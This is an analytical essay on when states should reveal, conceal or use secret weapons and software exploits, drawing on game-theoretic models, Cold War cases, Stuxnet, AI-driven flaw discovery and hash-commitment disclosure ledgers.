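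A holder can also disclose some exploits without losing anything. The group disclosed eight of the flaws in its collection, in some cases because it expected someone else to find them soon. A weak B could likewise disclose an exploit that was about to become useless, and A could not tell how much longer it would have stayed secret.

An exploit for A's air defences would be more convincing than one for a common phone. B would need the equipment or a copy of its software, and somewhere to test the attack, so fewer weak parties could produce one. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak. Every strong B can spare such an exploit, and half of weak Bs manage to get one and reveal it. After receiving the message, A should lower the chance that B is weak to 0.3 / 0.7, or 43 percent. That is still above one third, so A offers 20 and a strong B gains nothing by giving up its exploit.

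If B burns two exploits, and a weak B's chance of getting the second is also one half, the figure falls to 0.15 / 0.55, or 27 percent. A then makes the generous offer. But a weak B that bought one exploit may be able to buy another from the same seller, so the second may add little evidence. B could send a message that is harder to imitate by revealing a program it has already hidden inside A's network, because buying an exploit does not by itself give B access to that network. However, A would then search the network for other intrusions.

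Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge that burning one exploit may accidentally burn others, because several attacks may use the same way into a system and engineers who repair one flaw may notice another nearby. The opponent may also misunderstand the message, or may care more about the dispute than about the damage. They give the example that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a power cut.

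Even if a skilled B sends a genuine message, A doesn't know how much capability B has left. Ablon and Bogart found a low rate of rediscovery and offer two explanations, which may both be true. Software may contain so many flaws that different researchers find different ones, or the flaws may be very hard to find. If A's air defences are full of flaws, a B that found one can probably find more, and repairing the one it revealed won't help A much. If such flaws are rare, B may have revealed the only one it had.

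## When governments reveal secret weapons on purpose

Governments usually decide what to reveal about their weapons in peacetime, often years before anyone is bargaining over a particular dispute. They want a weapon to deter an attack and also to work if an attack comes. These aims conflict when the weapon depends on secrecy, because an enemy has to know about the weapon to be deterred by it, but may be able to counter it after learning how it works.

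Green and Long treat the Doomsday Machine in *Dr. Strangelove* as the extreme case of a weapon that loses no value when revealed, yet its owners kept it secret. The real Soviet Union made a similar mistake when it built Perimetr, a system for launching nuclear retaliation even if an attack had killed the country's leaders, and for some time told nobody (Mahnken 2020, *Selective Disclosure*). CANOPY WING, the supposed American method of disrupting Soviet command, is near the other extreme, because it would have lost most of its value if revealed.

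Robert Work, then the American deputy defence secretary, announced in 2016 that the United States would reveal some capabilities for deterrence and conceal others for use in war. This policy leaves open which capabilities to reveal and which to conceal.

### Substitutes and slow rivals

In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long argue that a state is more likely to reveal a clandestine capability if it has, or could develop, another way of doing the same job. They argue that it is also more likely to do so if it doubts that its rival can respond effectively.

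Both conditions reduce how much strength B loses by revealing a capability. If B knows of two flaws in A's air defences and either would disable the radars, B can show A one of them and still have a 0.7 chance of winning. B also keeps that chance if it knows of only one flaw but A can't repair it.

Green and Long's example of a capability that meets both conditions dates from 1983, when a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007. The Reagan administration released intercepted Soviet air defence messages to show that Moscow was lying about what had happened. The release revealed that the United States could listen to low-level voice traffic, but it had other sources of intelligence. New encryption and procedures would also have been expensive for the Soviets, and their air defence forces were slow to change and powerful enough to resist an overhaul. The political gain would last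 even if the Soviets changed their codes, because the lie had already been exposed.

Gains from revealing a capability in a crisis are harder to keep. In a 2021 interview with International Security, Long argued that a state at war will use its secret capability, while a state that reveals one in a crisis may have only a couple of years before its rival fixes the vulnerability and reopens the dispute.

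Suppose the land that A and B dispute is worth 10 a year for ten years. B reveals A's flaw, and A gives up 70 percent of the land. After two years, A has repaired the flaw and uses its restored strength to cut B's share to 30 percent. B receives 14 over the first two years and 24 over the other eight. That total of 38 is less than the 60 it could have expected from fighting at the start. Revealing the flaw is better for B only if A needs more than seven and a half years to repair it.

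Long thinks disclosure is most useful in peacetime, when it can influence what a rival builds. A rival can't recover money it has spent on the wrong kind of fleet.

### Hunting Soviet submarines

The main case in *Conceal or Reveal?* is the American effort to find Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s these missiles had short ranges, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the United States, and the US Navy was very good at tracking them. The submarines' movements could warn of Soviet preparations for a major war, and the Americans had few other sources of warning. They also thought the Soviets could counter the tracking fairly easily, for instance by making their submarines quieter. Both conditions favoured secrecy, and the United States did not reveal the capability.

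A spy ring led by John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, gave the secret away. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger concluded that Walker's spying had given Moscow data on weapons, sensors and naval tactics, according to the US Naval Institute's news service (USNI, 2014). In Long's account, the Soviets then radically changed their submarine programme. They built missiles with much longer ranges and kept the submarines in waters near home, known as bastions, where other Soviet forces could protect them. The Americans needed years to recover part of what they had lost.

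The leak explains some of these changes better than others. Perse (1986) notes in *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security*, a study for the Center for Naval Analyses, that before 1965 the United States openly said it would attack Soviet missile submarines in a war. The Soviets so had a reason to move them to safer waters whether or not Walker told them anything. Holmes adds that longer-range missiles let the Soviet navy follow an old preference for defence. Quieter submarines are better evidence of the leak's effect, because a navy has more reason to pay for them once it learns how well its enemy can hear the ones it has.

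By the 1980s the United States had regained some of its ability to find Soviet submarines and had become confident that the Soviets would struggle to build quiet ones even if they knew a lot about American methods. Admirals began to speak more openly, including in testimony to Congress. A former official told Green and Long that the aim was to show the Soviets "the mountain" of American military and industrial strength and convince them it was too high to climb. In January 1986 Admiral James Watkins, the head of the US Navy, wrote that in a war American forces would destroy Soviet missile submarines even if nobody had yet used nuclear weapons.

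Perse reviewed congressional hearings, defence secretaries' annual reports and other official statements from 1970 to 1985, and found that officials had implied this intention throughout. He therefore disagreed with the many observers who thought the policy was new and would alarm Moscow. In 1982, for example, the director of naval intelligence remarked that the new Soviet Typhoon submarines no longer had to leave home waters for oceans where they would be easier to find and destroy. A few official documents from 1980 to 1982 denied that the United States had such a mission, but Perse doubted that the Soviets believed them. His colleague Bradford Dismukes wrote in a covering memorandum that Watkins had almost certainly not surprised the Soviets, who had probably already taken whatever countermeasures they thought necessary and feasible.

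The timing supports Dismukes. An article that USNI (1985) published nine months before Watkins's called the Soviet bastions a tribute to American anti-submarine forces and discussed an estimate that up to two thirds of the Soviet navy's general-purpose forces would guard them. This arrangement helped the United States, because ships guarding the bastions could not fight elsewhere. But the Soviets had adopted it before the most explicit American disclosure, so that disclosure can't have caused it.

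The Americans disclosed that the mission existed and revealed part of its effect, but kept most of the method secret. Even the effect was not widely understood. ISSF, a scholarly forum on security studies, published a review of earlier research by Long and Green which concluded that American intelligence on mobile Soviet nuclear forces had been far better than most experts believed.

Long judges that the disclosures of the 1980s were fairly effective. The interview about the mountain is good evidence of what American officials intended, but it doesn't show what Soviet leaders concluded. The Americans may also have been overconfident, since the Soviet Union was deploying its first truly quiet nuclear submarines by the mid-1980s. *The Third Battle*, Cote's history of the contest, calls 1960 to 1980 the "Happy Time" and the following decade "Acoustic Parity". If the Americans were losing their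 advantage anyway, they gave up less by talking about it than Long's account implies.

### Bombers and a missile defence test

Mahnken, a former Pentagon official, considers another reason to reveal a weapon, which is to make the rival waste money defending against it. His main examples are American programmes of the late Cold War.

| Programme | What the United States showed | What it withheld | What the Soviet Union did |
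|---|---|---|---|
| B-1 bomber | Existence and general performance, from the start | Some technical details | Kept spending heavily on air defence and built a similar-looking bomber |
| F-117 stealth aircraft | The existence of stealth technology in 1980, the aircraft itself in November 1988 | That the aircraft was in service from 1983, and how its design worked | Raised air defence spending by 8 percent a year after 1983 |
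| B-2 stealth bomber | The main contractor in 1981, the cost in 1986, the aircraft in November 1988 | Its shape until 1988, and most technical details | Tried to obtain its secrets through spies |
| Homing Overlay Experiment | An interceptor hitting a missile warhead in 1984 | A plan to fake earlier hits, and help given to the interceptor's sensor | Took American missile defence seriously, though perhaps for other reasons |

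The B-1 depended little on secrecy, because a bomber that flies fast and very low is hard to stop even when the enemy expects it. American strategists thought it would encourage the Soviets to keep spending heavily on air defence, which took about 15 percent of their military budget. They were probably right that the spending would continue, but the Soviets were so attached to air defence that they might have spent as much without the B-1. The case therefore doesn't show that the bomber changed Soviet policy.

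Stealth aircraft, which are difficult to detect by radar, did benefit from secrecy. The Soviets could read about the research in the magazine *Aviation Week* as early as June 1975. In August 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown shocked the programme's managers by announcing a new technology that "alters the military balance significantly". Brown wanted partly to deflect criticism of President Carter's decision to cancel the B-1 bomber, and the election was less than three months away. The programme would also soon need a budget too large to hide. The Reagan administration, which had accused Carter's of playing politics with the secret, waited until two days after the 1988 election to unveil the F-117. The timing of both announcements fits American elections better than it fits any plan to influence Moscow.

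Good intelligence made the disclosures less risky. Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. A 1985 American intelligence estimate concluded that Soviet air defences would remain vulnerable to stealth aircraft for at least a decade because their sensors and computers were limited and Soviet weapons development was slow. In Green and Long's terms, the Americans had evidence that their rival would be slow to respond.

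American officials also seem to have misled the Soviets about how stealth aircraft worked. French intelligence had obtained documents, known as the Farewell Dossier, that showed which Western technologies Soviet spies were looking for. Someone who helped design the resulting deception campaign says that the Pentagon planted false information about stealth aircraft. In 1988 the CIA reported that the Soviets knew enough about stealth to anticipate future threats and perhaps to direct their research, but it had no evidence that they had built a system to counter it. This is the best of the Cold War examples of a government revealing that a weapon existed and some of what it could do, while protecting how it worked. But the evidence for the deception comes largely from someone who helped run it, and Soviet engineers might have failed without it.

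It is harder to tell whether stealth made the Soviets spend more. Their air defence budget began growing faster five years before the Pentagon unveiled the F-117, so the unveiling can't have been the cause. The 1980 announcement and the press reports may have contributed, but the Soviets were also preparing to face the B-1 and new cruise missiles. Mahnken reports that secrecy cost the Americans money too, adding perhaps 10 to 15 percent to the cost of the B-2.

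An older case shows more clearly a rival changing course. In the 1950s and 1960s, the United States worked on several aircraft that would fly very high and very fast, most of which never entered service. The Soviet Union responded with two expensive weapons, the MiG-25 fighter and the SA-5 missile, that were poorly suited to stopping the low-flying bombers the Americans actually used. Mahnken treats this as a model for getting a rival to invest in the wrong weapons. But the Americans had wanted at least some of those aircraft for themselves, so they probably owed much of the benefit to luck.

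In four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment between February 1983 and June 1984, the US Army tried to destroy a missile warhead by hitting it with an interceptor. The Army planned to blow up the target if the interceptor came close, so that the Soviets would mistake a near miss for a hit. The first three interceptors missed, and the fourth hit. In 1993 scientists who had worked on the project alleged that the fourth test was rigged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*.

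Congress's investigators reached a different conclusion in GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), finding that the Army had dropped the deception plan before the third test and that the plan had not affected the first two. In the fourth test, the interceptor did hit the target, guided by its own infrared sensor. However, the Defense Department had made the target easier for the sensor to find and had not told Congress. Mahnken writes that the plan was still in place for the third test, but GAO is the better source because it had the test records.

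Mahnken argues that American technology impressed Soviet leaders, and quotes Anatoly Dobrynin, their ambassador in Washington, who recalled that they treated "Reagan's statement as a real threat". Reagan announced his missile defence programme in March 1983, fifteen months before the only successful test. Dobrynin's recollection is therefore evidence about the effect of the speech and the reputation of American technology, but little evidence of what the test achieved.

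Mahnken suggests five things for a government to consider before it reveals a weapon:

- how much the rival thinks the weapon matters
- how the rival's bureaucracy will react
- how quickly the rival can counter the weapon
- how much effort that will take
- how soon the government itself can move on to something new

He warns that provoking a rival to spend money will be harder with China than it was with the Soviet Union, whose economy was far smaller than America's. The United States could afford to spend more on such an exchange than the Soviets did, but against China it would need to spend much less than its rival.

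### Other countries are watching

Green and Long's two conditions concern the holder of a secret and one rival. In *Correspondence* (2020), Green and Long and two critics of their article, Allison and Herzog, debate a further risk, that revealing a capability will help the technology spread.

This risk can be serious even when both of the original conditions favour disclosure. Suppose A can't counter B's secret capability and B has a substitute for it. B loses nothing in a war with A by revealing the capability, but C may learn enough to copy the method and use it against B. How much C learns depends on what B discloses. The United States publicly revealed the F-117 in 1988, but Russian engineers probably learned more after Serbian forces shot one down in 1999 and reportedly gave Russia pieces of the wreckage.

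Friends and neutral countries also judge who would win, often from appearances. Holmes cites the strategist Edward Luttwak, who argued that Soviet warships looked invincible because they carried their missiles, guns and antennas on deck. American ships stored missiles inside their hulls and looked weaker, although they were better in the ways that matter in combat. In 1955 the Soviet air force staged a flypast that made its small fleet of M-4 bombers look much larger. A parade or flypast may therefore prove that a weapon exists while misleading observers about its effect, and a rival who knows this will discount the next display.

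### Revealing a weapon in a crisis

Green and Long see limited value in revealing secrets during a crisis. Jensen and three colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology* (2024). In their model, an aggressor and a defender compete over something neither is willing to share. War would harm both, and each is unsure how strong the other is. When one state reveals a new weapon, its rival revises its estimate of who would win. The study describes the model in words, without equations, so it is unclear how much strength a state can lose by revealing a weapon and still benefit.

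Jensen and his colleagues identify three situations in which revealing a secret weapon makes sense. In one, a state is much stronger than its rival realises, and doing so can substitute for a more dangerous show of force. If China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, the United States might demonstrate a new weapon instead of sending aircraft carriers, provided it really had the advantage. Its position would be close to that of a strong B facing an A about to make a low offer. The demonstration works only if A notices it and interprets it correctly, so Jensen wants diplomacy and good intelligence to accompany it.

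A state can also use disclosure to restrain a reckless rival of about equal strength. The study draws on prospect theory, a psychological theory that people take bigger risks when they think they are losing. Revealing a new weapon is supposed to convince the rival that its gamble is worse than it thought. But Jensen suggests that a Chinese gamble over Taiwan might have more to do with economic decline and political struggles in Beijing than with military judgement. Leaders with those motives might go ahead even after learning that their odds were worse. Mahnken likewise doubts that unveiling a weapon in a crisis can override the politics that produced it.

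Finally, a state may reveal a weapon because a war elsewhere has made it look weak. Jensen expects Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States in the coming years, because its army's poor performance in Ukraine has lowered Western estimates of its strength. But Russia would have the same reason to pretend if it had nothing new. Western governments should therefore be especially sceptical of such announcements, and Russia would need a demonstration it could not fake to convince them.

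The same reasoning can also support keeping a weapon secret. Chinese leaders may see little need to reveal a new weapon if they judge American strength by the trouble American forces have had with drones in the Middle East, but they have more reason to do so if they judge it by how the United States helped blunt Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024.

In all three situations, the rival has to learn something about the weapon's effect, since knowing only that it exists would not change the rival's estimate much. The rival does not need to learn how the weapon works. The study illustrates these situations mostly with imagined crises over Taiwan and the South China Sea. It does not trace a past crisis in which one side backed down because the other revealed a weapon, so the three situations are still hypotheses. Jensen also acknowledges that a disclosure could cause escalation or give the rival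 time to develop a countermeasure.

A temporary gain may still be enough. Long accepts that gaining a couple of years is sometimes worthwhile, and Jensen values disclosure partly because it gives leaders time to find a way out. In the example of the ten-year dispute, B could accept losing the use of its flaw after two years if it expected to find another before A came back for the land.

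## When to use a capability that may work only once

If B keeps its knowledge of the flaw secret, it still has to decide when to exploit the flaw. Attacking A's radars may show A where the flaw is, so B may be able to use it only once. Waiting for a bigger crisis is also risky, because A may repair the flaw without learning that B knew about it. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, pointed out that double agents, broken codes, new weapons and sudden changes of routine all present the same choice, because each can surprise an enemy but using it usually risks showing the enemy how the surprise worked.

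Britain faced this choice whenever it acted on Ultra, the intelligence it got from reading German coded messages. If British forces were in the right place too often, the Germans might suspect that their codes had been broken. One author claimed that British leaders knowingly left Coventry exposed to the raid of November 1940 to protect Ultra, but Axelrod notes that the historians Michael Howard and David Kahn dispute this.

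Axelrod used a dice game to show how much patience is worth. His figures fit a game in which a player loses the number of dollars shown on each roll until deciding to play a surprise, and then wins double the number on that roll. Playing on the first roll brings $7 on average. The best policy is to wait for a three or more, which brings $8.25 on average. A player who holds out for a six wins $12 but loses an average of $15 first, for a net loss of $3.

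Axelrod proved that in models of this type the best policy is always to wait when the stakes are below a certain threshold and act when they are above it. In a broader class of models, where the present situation affects what comes next, a threshold may not be the best rule.

### The price of using it

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, applied this idea to exploits and other ways into an opponent's computers. They define persistence, *P*, as the chance that a capability left unused now will still work in the next period, usually a year, and stealth, *S*, as the chance that it will still work then if it is used now. Hall and Rowe (2018), in *Options for Persistence of Cyberweapons*, criticize writers for treating "single-use" and "perishable" as synonyms when describing cyberweapons. A single-use weapon has low stealth and a perishable one has low persistence, and a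 weapon can be either without being the other.

B knows what it would gain by using the exploit this year, *s*, but only the odds of different gains in later years. Let *V* be the exploit's value to B at the start of a year, before B learns that year's stakes. Earlier, *w* was the chance that B is weak, but here it is the discount factor. If *w* is 0.9, a gain next year is worth 90 percent of the same gain today.

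If B uses the exploit now, it gets *s* and keeps a chance *S* of having an exploit worth *V* next year, for a total of *s* + *wSV*. If B waits, it gets nothing this year but has a better chance of still having the exploit, which is worth *wPV*. B should therefore use it when *s* + *wSV* is at least *wPV*, or when the stakes are at least

*T* = *w*(*P* − *S*)*V*.

This threshold is the expected future value lost by using the exploit. *P* − *S* is how much use reduces the exploit's chance of surviving the year, and *wV* is the value of an exploit that survives.

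*V* in turn depends on how B plans to use the exploit. Let *h* be the chance that the stakes in any year reach B's threshold, and *G* the average stakes when they do. Then

*V* = *h*(*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *h*)*wPV*,

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *hG* / (1 − *wP* + *hw*(*P* − *S*)).

Axelrod and Iliev find the best threshold by calculating *V* for every possible threshold and choosing the one that gives the highest *V*. The formula for *T* gives the same answer and makes it easier to see why B waits or acts.

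### Rolling for the stakes

In their main example, the stakes each year are the roll of a die. Let *w* be 0.9 and *S* be 0.3. The figure for stealth is roughly realistic, because Axelrod and Iliev cite research in which the average attack with a zero-day went on for 312 days before anyone discovered it. If the risk of discovery were the same every day, 31 percent of such attacks would last a full year. (The attacks actually lasted anywhere from 19 days to 30 months.)

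| B uses the exploit on | *V* if *P* = 0.8 | *V* if *P* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Any roll | 4.79 | **4.79** |
| 2 or more | 5.09 | 4.76 |
| 3 or more | **5.17** | 4.48 |
| 4 or more | 4.95 | 3.91 |
| 5 or more | 4.26 | 3.01 |
| 6 only | 2.82 | 1.72 |

With persistence at 0.8, B does best by waiting for a 3 or more. The threshold is 0.9 × 0.5 × 5.17, or about 2.3, so a roll of 3 is worth the risk to the exploit but a roll of 2 isn't. With persistence at 0.5, the threshold is 0.9 × 0.2 × 4.79, or about 0.9, which is below the lowest roll, so B uses the exploit whatever the stakes. B stops waiting for a 3 when persistence falls below about 0.74, and stops waiting at all below about 0.53. The two columns agree in the top row because a holder that never waits doesn't benefit from persistence.

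Low persistence favours early use because an exploit that will probably stop working anyway is hardly worth saving. Low stealth favours waiting, because B then loses more of the exploit's future value by using it. With persistence still at 0.8, B would wait for stakes of 2 or more if stealth were 0.5, and would use the exploit at any stakes if stealth were 0.7.

The stakes in world politics are more uneven than the rolls of a die, because a rare crisis can matter far more than an ordinary year. Axelrod and Iliev suggest replacing the six rolls with stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.3, B's best policy is then to wait until the stakes are 16 or 32, even though it has a 29 percent chance of losing the exploit before using it. For a criminal who sells stolen credit card numbers, the stakes vary little from year to year, so the best policy is to start at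 once and continue for as long as the exploit works.

Peace can also make the holder of a secret less willing to wait. If the secret has the same chance of leaking every year, and important events are rare in peacetime, it may well leak before the next one. Axelrod credits William Harris with the point that a state expecting a long peace therefore has a reason to use a secret to influence what its rival builds. Long's case for disclosure in peacetime relies on the same kind of influence.

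### Stuxnet and three other cases

Axelrod and Iliev apply the model to four cases, starting with Stuxnet, the worm that disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Because Stuxnet needed four zero-days, they infer that its persistence was low. This inference is sound, because if each flaw independently had the 13.5 percent yearly risk of discovery implied by Ablon and Bogart's average, the chance of all four staying undiscovered for a year would be only 56 percent.

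Stuxnet was also stealthy. It made centrifuges speed up in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, while the control panel showed normal readings, and it went undetected for 17 months. The stakes were high because delaying Iran was worth much more before it could build a bomb than after. Under the model, the best choice was therefore to use Stuxnet as soon as possible, and the attackers apparently did. The attack delayed Iran by perhaps six months. But the worm spread beyond the plant, and Axelrod and Iliev suspect that the attackers had given too little weight to the consequences. The attack weakened the norm against industrial sabotage by computer and alerted the owners of power stations and other infrastructure in the United States and elsewhere to the danger.

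Soon afterwards Iran attacked the oil company Saudi Aramco, reaching 30,000 of its workstations but not the isolated networks that ran its critical equipment. The company quickly noticed and stopped the attack, and cleaned up within four days. An attack with so little stealth should have been worth saving for high stakes. Axelrod and Iliev argue that the stakes were high, because Iran presumably needed to show audiences at home and abroad that it was not passive. Errors in the program suggest that the attackers were in a hurry, but that is weak evidence of how much Iran stood to gain.

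The Chinese army's long campaign of computer espionage is harder to explain, because the stakes were ordinary and vigilant targets often caught it. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its methods to become useless soon anyway, or expected many targets to be too careless to notice. Either expectation would justify a low threshold for using them, but Axelrod and Iliev have no separate evidence of what China expected.

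In the fourth case, the decision went against the model. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had hit a Japanese patrol ship. China, which supplied 97 percent of the world's exports of rare earths, materials used in electronics and cars, stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days, but importing countries then began investing in other sources. Because the capability had high persistence and low stealth, China should have saved it for higher stakes according to the model, and Axelrod and Iliev conclude that it acted too soon. They may have underestimated the capability's stealth, because when China restricted rare-earth exports again in 2025, some foreign car factories had to stop work.

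These cases illustrate the model but don't test it. Axelrod and Iliev treat timing that fits the model as what it predicts and timing that doesn't as the state's mistake. That is reasonable for a model meant to advise decision makers, but it means that none of the four cases could have counted against the model. They also estimated the stakes, stealth and persistence after seeing what the state did. A test would need estimates made beforehand and would need to include capabilities that their holders decided not to use, most of which are still secret.

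### Use it or lose it

Axelrod and Iliev expected the growing trade in zero-days to lead holders to use their exploits sooner and at lower stakes. With more people looking for flaws, rediscovery would be more common and an unused exploit would be less likely to stay usable. AI systems that find flaws for software makers to repair should have the same effect, possibly much faster.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic planned to work with 40 partner organisations to find and repair more. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, asked whether this would start a rush to use stockpiled exploits. Holders who expect their exploits to stop working soon have little time to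 use them, so the months in which defences improve fastest could also be unusually dangerous.

The post, whose author disclaims any substantial background in cybersecurity, also lists reasons why this might not happen. AI might find different flaws from the most valuable ones in human stockpiles, in which case those exploits would last about as long as they do now. Even where the flaws overlap, a patch protects only the owners who install it, and some are slow to do so. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy institute IAPS, cites a survey in which only 15 percent of organisations running industrial equipment applied patches at least monthly. An exploit against a power station may therefore outlast one against a browser by years.

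The post's second reason is that a great crisis may matter so much more than everyday use that waiting is still worthwhile. The model only partly supports this. With stakes of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a fall in persistence from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers B's best threshold from 16 to 4. B still saves the exploit in years with stakes of 1 or 2, but it now uses it in years with stakes of 4 or 8, when it would previously have waited.

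The post also suggests that holders who expect to have powerful AI tools of their own will value their present stockpiles less and so feel less urgency. In the model, easy replacement should instead make B readier to attack, because B gains just as much from using an exploit today and has no reason to save one it can easily replace. B would, however, mind less if an unused exploit expired.

According to the post, the improvement in AI was foreseeable, so any rush could have begun earlier. Google counted 100 zero-days used in attacks in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025 (Paganini, 2026, *Google GTIG*), which shows no sign of a rush before 2026.

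Attacks increased in 2026. Google counted 141 newly disclosed flaws that attackers exploited between January and August, compared with 127 in all of 2025, according to a news story about the company's research (Greig, 2026, *Google*). That is about two thirds more per month. But Google attributed the rise to attackers exploiting dangerous flaws more quickly, "rather than a flood of new zero-days". VulnCheck's figures for the first half of the year fit this explanation, as they show a fall in the share of flaws that attackers had used by the day of publication.

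This is fairly good evidence against a rush of conspicuous attacks, but it doesn't rule out a rush of attacks that are hard to detect. If attacks typically last 312 days before discovery, around 60 percent of those that began in mid-April would still be undetected at the end of August. A holder under pressure might also prefer spying to sabotage, because spying is usually harder to notice, and a program hidden in a network may keep working after the owner fixes the flaw that let it in.

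AI may reduce stealth as well as persistence. In *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, Schneier (2026) quotes a programmer whose AI agents found an exploit before the public patch was available, from only a rough idea of the flaw. An attack that gives investigators even a small clue could then expose the whole method. In the die example, if persistence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 and stealth stays at 0.3, B uses the exploit on any roll. If stealth also falls to 0.1, B waits for a roll of 2 or more. Lower stealth offsets part of the pressure to act that lower persistence creates, but the exploit is worth 3.9, down from 5.2 before either fell.

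A government can also report a flaw to the software's maker, which protects its own citizens. It gives up less by doing so when the exploit would soon have stopped working anyway. In *After the Flood*, Healey and Daniel (2026) argue that AI is finding so many flaws that the United States needs to change how it decides which ones to keep for its own operations.

### Opponents and other holders

The model leaves out the opponent's choices. It assumes that persistence and stealth are fixed and that the stakes vary at random, whatever anyone does. Axelrod warned in 1979 that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes become large. An opponent following a threshold rule behaves predictably for years because it is saving its surprises for when the stakes are high. Axelrod and Iliev similarly advise defenders not to judge their vulnerability by the attacks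 they see in quiet times.

An opponent that takes this advice will be more careful in a crisis. Suppose A disconnects some systems whenever the stakes reach 5 or 6, so that B's exploit works only half the time. Those rolls are then worth 2.5 and 3 to B. The exploit's value falls from 5.2 to 3.7, and B should use it on a roll of 2 or more instead of 3 or more. Good defences in a crisis can therefore lead an attacker to strike earlier, when the stakes are lower.

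If two sides, A and B, both hold secret weapons, each may make the other less willing to wait. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined whether a small initial chance of attack could grow because each side fears what the other fears. Exploits could produce a similar spiral if A's attack would shut down the network that B needs for its own attack. The persistence of B's exploit then depends on how long A is willing to wait, which depends on what A expects B to do.

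The same thing can happen between two holders who are not in conflict. Suppose B and C know of the same flaw, and each rolls its own die every year. The flaw survives a year with probability 0.8 if neither uses it, and each use multiplies that chance by three eighths, so a single use leaves the usual 0.3. If C waits for a 3 or more, C's attacks reduce the persistence of B's exploit to 0.47, and B should use it on a 2 or more. But if C reasons in the same way, both should use it on any roll. Each holder's exploit is then worth 3.89. It would be worth 3.97 if both waited for a 3 or more, but neither can count on the other to wait, and they may not even know that they share a flaw.

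### Saving the secret by settling

The model also leaves out bargaining. B can gain from its exploit only by using it, whereas Fearon asks why two sides would fight when both could do better by settling. Adding the exploit's future value to the example of A and B changes two of the earlier results.

One is the condition for revealing the flaw, which counted only the strength that B would lose in the present dispute. B would also lose whatever the flaw might be worth later. But a war that uses the exploit puts that value at risk as well. If *D* is the chance that the flaw survives disclosure to A, B does better by revealing it than by fighting only if

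100(*p* − *q*) + *w*(*S* − *D*)*V* < 20*a*.

If an attack would expose the flaw as surely as disclosure would, *S* equals *D* and the condition doesn't change. If B could use the exploit without A learning how the attack worked, B has an extra reason to keep it secret.

The other result is that strong B always fights when A offers 20. B expects 60 from a war, which is 40 more than it gets by accepting. B could instead take the 20, let A think it is weak, and save the exploit for a later dispute. It should do so if *w*(*P* − *S*)*V* is more than 40. With persistence at 0.8 and stealth at 0.3, the exploit must be worth more than about 89 to B in future disputes. A valuable enough exploit can therefore prevent a war now, though B gets less from this dispute and A never learns that war was close. If faster patching cuts persistence to 0.5, the exploit must be worth more than 222 before B accepts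 20, so B becomes more likely to fight.

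## Proving possession without showing the method

The argument that secrets cause wars assumes that B can't prove its strength without showing A the flaw. Cryptography offers two possible ways around this. B can publish a fingerprint of a secret text now and the text itself later, or it can convince A that it has a working exploit without ever revealing the exploit. Researchers have tried both methods on real software flaws, and in 2026 Google used them to announce an attack on the cryptography that protects Bitcoin that needs fewer computing resources than earlier attacks.

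### Fingerprints of secret texts

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string of characters. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the string to the text, or to find two texts that produce the same string. If B publishes the string (a hash commitment) today and the text next year, A can run the text through the function to check that B hasn't changed it.

The text also has to be hard to guess. If B committed to the sentence "The flaw is in program 17", A could hash that sentence with the number of each program it owns and see which hash matched B's. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to the text.

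The AI company Anthropic (2026) keeps a public ledger of hash commitments to software flaws that its Claude models have found. On 2 November 2026 the ledger had 7,349 entries. According to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), each commitment is the hash of a document with fields for the affected project, the version and location of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it and the hash of a file that triggers it. Outsiders can see more of an entry as time passes.

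| Stage | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|
| Before Anthropic tells the software's maintainers | The hash and a date |
| After it tells them | Also the discovery date and any ratings of how serious the flaw is |
| After the disclosure deadline | Also the project, the type of flaw and usually the whole document |

An unopened entry proves very little. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues published Anthropic's first hashes of this kind in April 2026, in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, and noted that the files behind them "could be empty". A hash shows only that Anthropic had settled on some text by the time it published the hash. The entry's date comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the hash first appeared, so an outsider who wants a reliable date has to find the oldest independent copy of the ledger that contains the hash. The number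 of entries also doesn't show how many secrets Anthropic holds, because the ledger keeps entries that the company has opened, withdrawn or marked as duplicates.

Once Anthropic publishes the document behind a hash, anyone can check that the two match and test the flaw on the software version the document names. If both checks succeed, Anthropic must have known about a real flaw by the time it published the hash. But the flaw is then no longer secret. An unopened hash from B therefore gives A no evidence that B knows of a flaw, since a weak B could hash any document. B can't open the hash to prove it without giving A the flaw.

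The holder also decides whether to open an entry. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* found that nearly three weeks after the ledger's launch, ten entries were past Anthropic's 90-day deadline and still closed.

Hashes are more useful to a party that expects many disputes. Suppose B commits to every flaw it finds in common software, and opens an entry whenever somebody else reports the same flaw. B loses little by opening it then, and A learns how long B had known. A can also estimate how many flaws B has. At the yearly discovery rate of 13.5 percent implied by Ablon and Bogart's average, a B that opens 13 or 14 entries a year probably holds about 100 flaws. A weak B can add as many empty entries as it likes, but it can't open them to match the flaws that outsiders report. This works less well for flaws in A's air defences, because A would repair them without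 announcing it and B wouldn't know that it could safely open the entries.

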